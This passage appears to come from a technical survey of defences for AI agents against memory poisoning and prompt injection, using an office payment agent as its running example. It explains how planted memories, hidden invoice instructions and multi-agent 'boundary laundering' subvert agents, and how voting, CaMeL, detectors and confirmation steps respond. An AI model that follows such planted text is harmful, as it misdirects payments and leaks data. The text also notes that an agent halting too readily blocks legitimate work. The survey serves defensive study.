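The trust score is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for text from outside. An outside entry outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 w_t / w_s, where w_t is the weight on trust and w_s the weight on similarity. Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, which makes this margin 0.175. Karunanidhi's false memories imitated the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the genuine evidence was, so the ranking had almost no effect. Changing w_s to 0.45 and w_t to 0.35 raises the margin to 0.54. This is enough to rank the false memories below the genuine evidence, but nearly everything else from outside also ranks below trusted entries.

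| Accuracy (%) | No trust ranking | Shipped weights | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories come from outside | 30.0 | 31.7 | 47.5 |
| False memories, plus harmless outside text | 31.7 | – | 70.0 |
| No attack, but the genuine evidence comes from outside | 85.8 | – | 4.2 |

The 70% is a best case because the harmless outside text never contained an answer, so removing it also removed distractors. In the last row, the stronger weights kept the genuine evidence from the model on all 120 questions. An attacker could exploit this by getting a genuine source labelled as untrusted, without planting anything false.

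Karunanidhi concludes that no choice of weights would work here, and proposes limiting how many of the retrieved places untrusted text may occupy, while reserving some for it so that it never disappears entirely. No one in these studies has built or tested such a limit. The retriever returned 15 memories per question, 3 of them false, so a limit of 3 would have changed nothing, and accuracy would still have fallen to 30%. With a limit of 1, a false memory would probably still take the one place open to untrusted text, ahead of any genuine evidence from outside, because a false memory ranked first for every question.

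A limit of one retrieved page per source could stop an uploader who plants five supplier pages from getting more than one of them retrieved. An attacker with five accounts could still get all five retrieved, so the limit depends on how well the company knows who is behind each account.

A larger store makes planted entries less effective but does not stop them from working. *MemPoison* (2026) tested the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT with up to 500 records. As the store grew, attacks became less effective, but the agents also became less accurate on ordinary tasks, probably because useful memories were harder to find too. At 500 records, the rate of corrupted behaviour was still 39% to 44%. On Mem0, the rate was about 21% when the system searched by embeddings alone instead of merging the results with a keyword search. Merging the two kinds of search also helped the attacker in MemoryGraft.

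### Voting across isolated passages

A defence can also limit the damage from false text that reaches the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind with a proven guarantee. Normally, a single planted passage can change how the model treats the others. RobustRAG divides the passages into separate groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

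Suppose the office agent retrieves ten passages and reads each one separately. Two are planted. Of the eight honest passages, six give the printer's correct account and two give an old one. At worst, both planted passages back the old account, and the correct one still wins by 6 votes to 4. Now suppose four are planted and the six honest passages split 5 to 1. The planted votes can bring the wrong account level at 5 to 5, so the correct answer is no longer safe. With c honest votes for the correct answer, at most w honest votes for any one wrong answer, and p planted passages, the correct answer is certain to win if

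c > w + p

The condition doesn't depend on the content of the planted passages, so it holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Researchers call a defence with this guarantee certified.

Real answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should count as one vote. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. The second combines the groups' probabilities for the next token at every step. Because no probability can exceed 1, each group has limited influence.

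On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues could prove for 38% of the questions that the answer would stay correct under any attack of the assumed size, which in most of their tests was one planted passage among ten. Actual attacks did much less harm than the worst case allows. RobustRAG cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and of injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%.

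Voting can't help unless the honest passages that contain the answer outnumber the planted ones. For example, if only the supplier page gives the printer's account number, two planted passages outvote it, no matter how many old invoices the agent also retrieves.

This method works poorly for questions that require combining several documents. One document might say that the printer's parent company now collects its payments, and another might give the parent company's account. Read alone, neither shows where to send the money, so both votes are lost. Larger groups might bring the two documents together, but they leave fewer votes, and one planted passage can then spoil a whole group's answer. Reading documents separately should also hinder InceptionRAG, because its false answer depends on combining two passages.

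The size of this loss is unclear. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified RobustRAG on HotpotQA under attack, and it got 5% of answers right. In a smaller rerun at several settings it got 53% to 67%, and they couldn't explain the difference. RobustRAG also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question in their tests, while the default version of TRIS usually needs one.

### Successors to RobustRAG

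*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to passages from more reliable sources. As Sharma describes it, the method links passages that contradict each other and looks for the largest set without contradictions. With many documents, it works on random samples in which reliable documents appear more often, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. The method uses search rank, which Xiang and colleagues had ignored because attackers can manipulate it.

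Both methods assume a fixed collection of documents, whereas an agent's memory keeps growing and an attacker can keep adding to it. The second part of SMSR is meant for this case, and for the signed but false entries that its tags can't stop. It retrieves the 20 best signed entries, draws 5 of them at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times and returns the most common verdict. If one of the 20 entries is planted, each draw includes it with probability 5/20 = 0.25, and the attacker needs it in at least three of the five draws:

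10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104

In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, below the 10.4% bound. The bound rises to 40% with two planted entries and 68% with three. Keeping it at about 10% would require retrieving 39 entries when two are planted and 57 when three are, so the defence also depends on limiting how much each user can write. When the attacker worked only through ordinary queries, SMSR reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. Each question requires ten model calls, five to answer and five to judge the answers.

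The judge compares answers by meaning. In a single run of the 15 scenarios with a smaller store, counting identically worded answers let the attack succeed 93% of the time, because the false answers were all worded alike while the model said "I don't know" in many different ways. Counting by meaning reduced the attack's success rate to 13%, although the rate was 38% over 450 trials.

But the random draws that leave out a planted entry can also leave out the genuine one. If a single memory holds the printer's account number, three quarters of the draws won't include it, and the agent will probably say that it doesn't know. Sharma found that accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but measured this with a store of ten entries, where each draw includes half of them. The judge also labels answers as correct, malicious or neither. In a real company, nobody could tell it the correct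 answer in advance. (With three labels, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones, a case the bound leaves out.)

Sharma also tested a check in the style of A-MemGuard, which compares the agent's answer with what the model would say without its memory. It did about as well against one planted entry, with an attack success rate of 3.8%, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Detectors that watch retrieval

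If planted text gets past these defences, a company could still try to spot its use in the agent's logs. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested a detector that looks for cases where the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends data out. It looks for this sequence because an agent must retrieve a planted address from memory before it can send data there.

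The detector depends on the lookup appearing in the log. When the agent used a tool to search its memory, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks. When the surrounding software put the planted text into the context automatically, the detector flagged none of 57. It would presumably also miss these attacks in HERMES, which loads its saved memories automatically. A company can fix this by also logging what its software retrieves on the agent's behalf, which common monitoring tools already support.

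Better logs would not remove the false alarms, because agents often look up an address before sending a legitimate email. The detector flagged all 60 harmless emails in one test, and between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions across 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alerts would be genuine. A check for outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, and requiring both signs still flagged 45%. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. The office agent looks up an account before every supplier payment, so a payment version of this detector would flag them all.

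## Defences when the agent reads and acts

If every check at the store fails, the office agent's context may hold an invoice with a hidden instruction or a supplier page with a false account number. Developers can prepare for this by training the model to treat retrieved text as data, not instructions. They can also build the surrounding software so that retrieved text can't cause certain actions, however the model interprets it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call these in-band and out-of-band defences.

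### Training a model to treat retrieved text as data

OpenAI's 2024 instruction hierarchy ranks the text in a context by source, with the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. Training on examples where these sources conflict teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking one. SecAlign uses pairs of replies to a document that contains an injection, and trains the model to prefer the reply that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

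SQL injection was a similar problem for databases. Programmers solved it by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text, which works because SQL's grammar separates commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and even a legitimate invoice contains instructions, such as an order to pay within 30 days, so the model has to judge which ones the user would want it to act on.

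That judgement often failed in the older models for which Narisetty and colleagues collected results. Existing attacks got past the instruction hierarchy in GPT-4o mini with success scores of 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two test sets. SecAlign originally reported attack success scores near zero, but an attack optimised against it reached 0.46 on one of these sets and 0.88 on the other. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, also lost most of its protection on LongPIBench's full-length documents.

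### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew how each defence worked and could adapt to it. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, according to a summary by Narisetty and colleagues. The success rate was 96% against Meta-SecAlign, above 90% against Prompt Guard, and above 95% both against marking retrieved text and against repeating the user's request after it. Human attackers reached a success rate of 100%.

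The original figures measured resistance to a fixed list of attacks, but readers took them to measure resistance to real attackers. The new figures apply to a determined attacker who can keep trying, so they don't mean that nine in ten malicious invoices would succeed. A fraudster who sends one invoice a month and never sees the agent's response has far less to learn from. The results also suggest caution about MINE and PISanitizer, which did well against adaptive attacks devised by their own designers, a milder test than an independent attempt to break them.

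### What the developers' figures measure

AI developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table combines figures from several cards and from press accounts of them. A dash marks an unknown condition.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
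| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | No | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 1 | Yes | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | – | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | – | – | 2.9% |

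The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that all 200 attacks on the same model in a coding environment failed, so a model can look safe or unsafe depending on where it works. The figures for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, also come from VentureBeat. In the browser test, the model resisted about two thirds of attempts by itself, and the safeguards, which are extra checks around the model, stopped nearly all of the rest.

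The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 2.0% in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says injection robustness is the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8. Zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is a good result, but if the scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same calculation as for Chen's 27 runs.

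The OpenAI figures are second-hand. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post by a German IT company, gives 8.5% for Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives Sol a robustness score equivalent to a 2.9% failure rate. Both models blocked 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, but an office agent mostly faces indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap between direct and indirect injections in the earlier GPT-5.6.

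The last column can't be used to rank these models, because the rates may allow different numbers of attempts, and an attacker who can try more often is more likely to succeed. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so nobody can reliably calculate a repeated-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts is consistent with any single-attempt rate between 0.13% and 2.0%. Sol's 2.9% would be clearly worse than Opus 5's result if it describes single attempts, but might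 be about as good if it allows many.

Figures from the same company can be just as hard to compare. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, and reported that 8.0% of individual attacks succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Opus 4.8's 31.5% comes from a different test, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model is easier to attack. In the same table as that result, the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse, at 50.7%.

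Google's comparable figure is for an older model. The Decoder reports that attack rates reached as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the benchmark used to test Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence of how Gemini 4 would perform. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models than those in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe models released in November.

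*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. The competition was separate from the companies' own tests, although staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes helped write the paper. The results appeared in March, so they predate Opus 5 and GPT-6.

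### CaMeL on the office agent

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, builds on programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. It doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail, and the example of the office agent's invoice shows how they work together.

The employee asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from the printing firm. A privileged model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but no documents. It writes the whole plan as a short program:

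```
invoice  = read_file("printing invoice")
amount   = ask_reader("What amount is due?", invoice)
supplier = look_up_supplier("printing firm")
send_payment(supplier.account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At the second line it passes the invoice to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the expected type, here an amount of money. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the firm's correspondence, the instruction may well mislead the model, but the worst result is a wrong amount. The program has no line that sends email, and the model's output cannot add one.

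The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. The amount is labelled as coming from an outsider's invoice, and the account number as coming from the supplier register. Before the payment goes out, a policy written by the company's developers checks these labels. It might require that the account number come from the register, and allow an amount from an invoice only if it matches the purchase order. If a plan included an email, a policy could check whether the recipient is allowed to read everything in it.

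Labels of this kind enforce Chen and colleagues' distinction between storing an item and letting it influence a decision. Writing the policies takes care, though. A sample policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted text. This policy would stop the office agent from paying any invoice, because the amount always comes from the invoice.

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injection attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, which require the plan to change along the way. For the same reason, it can't carry out a request to do everything on a to-do list, since its privileged model would have to plan the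 work without reading the list.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

CaMeL checks a policy only when a tool call is about to happen. *CaMeLoT*, from September 2026, adds a check of the entire plan before any tool runs. Software turns the program into a set of states and possible transitions, then searches every path for a violation of rules written in temporal logic. For a supplier whose account has changed, the telephone rule could read

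A[ ¬pay U call_confirmed ]

The rule requires that on all paths (A), no payment happens until (U) a call has confirmed the account. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model rewrites the plan. The rule has an advantage over even a pinned rule because it stays outside the model's context, where compaction can't remove it. The method can reject safe plans because it treats a loop as if it could run any number of times.

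Another successor deals with teams of agents. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another makes payments and a third coordinates them, each with its own CaMeL. The coordinator may paste an attacker's text from an invoice into its request to the payments agent. The payments agent's privileged model then trusts that text because it treats the coordinator as its user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this boundary laundering. In their demonstration with GPT-5.2, an instruction planted in a database of job applicants led a notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider, although all three agents ran CaMeL.

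The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents two channels. One carries requests, which must not depend on anything a tool returned. The other carries data with its labels, and the content never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

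Nearly all of the 12.9% comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the defence can close a vulnerability than that current models benefit from it. The drawback is clearer, because on a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The two-channel rule lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two.

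Labels can still miss leaks. Suppose a plan emails the printer to postpone an order only if a confidential file mentions a merger. A printer who receives the email learns about the merger, though no text from the file has left the company. The absence of an email can also reveal information, and CaMeL attaches no label in a branch the program never enters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyses this kind of leak formally and notes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks.

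None of these designs has faced an independent attack on the scale of *The Attacker Moves Second*. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools of this type, ran a small test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On a subset of AgentDojo with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps only because its wording was less persuasive to the agent. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

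### Safe actions and false answers

Suppose the employee asks for a report on last year's printing costs, and someone has uploaded a summary that gives €48,000 instead of €18,000. The privileged model plans to find the cost documents, extract the total and write the report. The quarantined model correctly reads €48,000, the interpreter labels it as coming from an upload, and the report goes to the employee who asked for it. No step violates CaMeL's policies, but the total is wrong. Harm done through text alone is explicitly outside what CaMeL is meant to stop. The employee may then cancel the printer's contract because of the report, and no policy on the agent's tools can prevent that.

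False data can also misdirect an agent within an approved plan. The plan might call the supplier if the account has changed and pay directly if it hasn't. A false note that the account is unchanged then makes the program pay without calling. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, since both branches were in the plan. They also ran their experiments without any policies on labels, so the 0.0% covers added steps but not false values.

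A policy that relies on labels helps here only if the labels are right. If the supplier register is labelled as trusted and an insider has put a false account number in it, the policy will allow that number. The deployed form of FIDES, a related system from 2025, treats a value as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

The gap also shows up in trained models. In Gray Swan's test, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts. In HAE-GEO, the same model endorsed the invented brands it saw far more often, even with a cautionary prompt. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model can learn to refuse instructions from an untrusted source without getting any better at doubting that source's claims. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect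 an attack confined to another. This doesn't hold for every design, since a label can carry information from one layer to the next, but it fits this case.

### Second sources, abstention and confirmation

To catch a false figure, the agent could compare the printing total with the company's ledger, or the account number with a register that uploaders can't edit. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting one source and, independently, a 2% chance of corrupting the other, the chance of corrupting both is only 0.1%. The check is worthless if the register was filled in from the uploaded page. It also creates work, because honest records go out of date. If each source is wrong 3% of the time for ordinary reasons, the two will disagree in about 6% of cases, and someone would have to sort out three or four invoices in a batch of sixty.

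When no second source exists, the agent can decline to act. If a wrong payment costs L, stopping costs c and the agent puts the probability of error at p, it should stop when

p > c / L

For a €5,000 invoice and €10 of a clerk's time, the threshold is 0.2%, so even a slight doubt is enough to justify stopping. But convincing false evidence leaves the agent with no doubt. In DeepStress, one agent declined much less often when its documents were relevant but false than when they were irrelevant. An agent that stops readily also makes it easier to block legitimate payments, for example with blocker documents. For the cost report, it may be better to give the figure with its source and say that nothing else confirms it.

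When untrusted data must drive an important action, CaMeL asks the user. Narisetty and colleagues object that the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and that the requests wear out the user's attention. If one payment in 600 is fraudulent and the agent asks about every payment, the clerk will approve 599 good payments for each bad one and is likely to stop reading the requests long before a bad one arrives. If the agent asks only when an account is new or has changed, the requests are rare enough for the clerk to pay attention to them. Each request should show the account number and where it came from, because a summary written by the agent may repeat an attacker's false claim.

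The telephone rule is a confirmation of this sort, and it also adds a second source. It works only if the clerk dials a number the company already had, since a number printed on the fraudulent invoice would reach the fraudster. The call takes a few minutes per changed account, and the payment must wait until someone at the printing firm answers.
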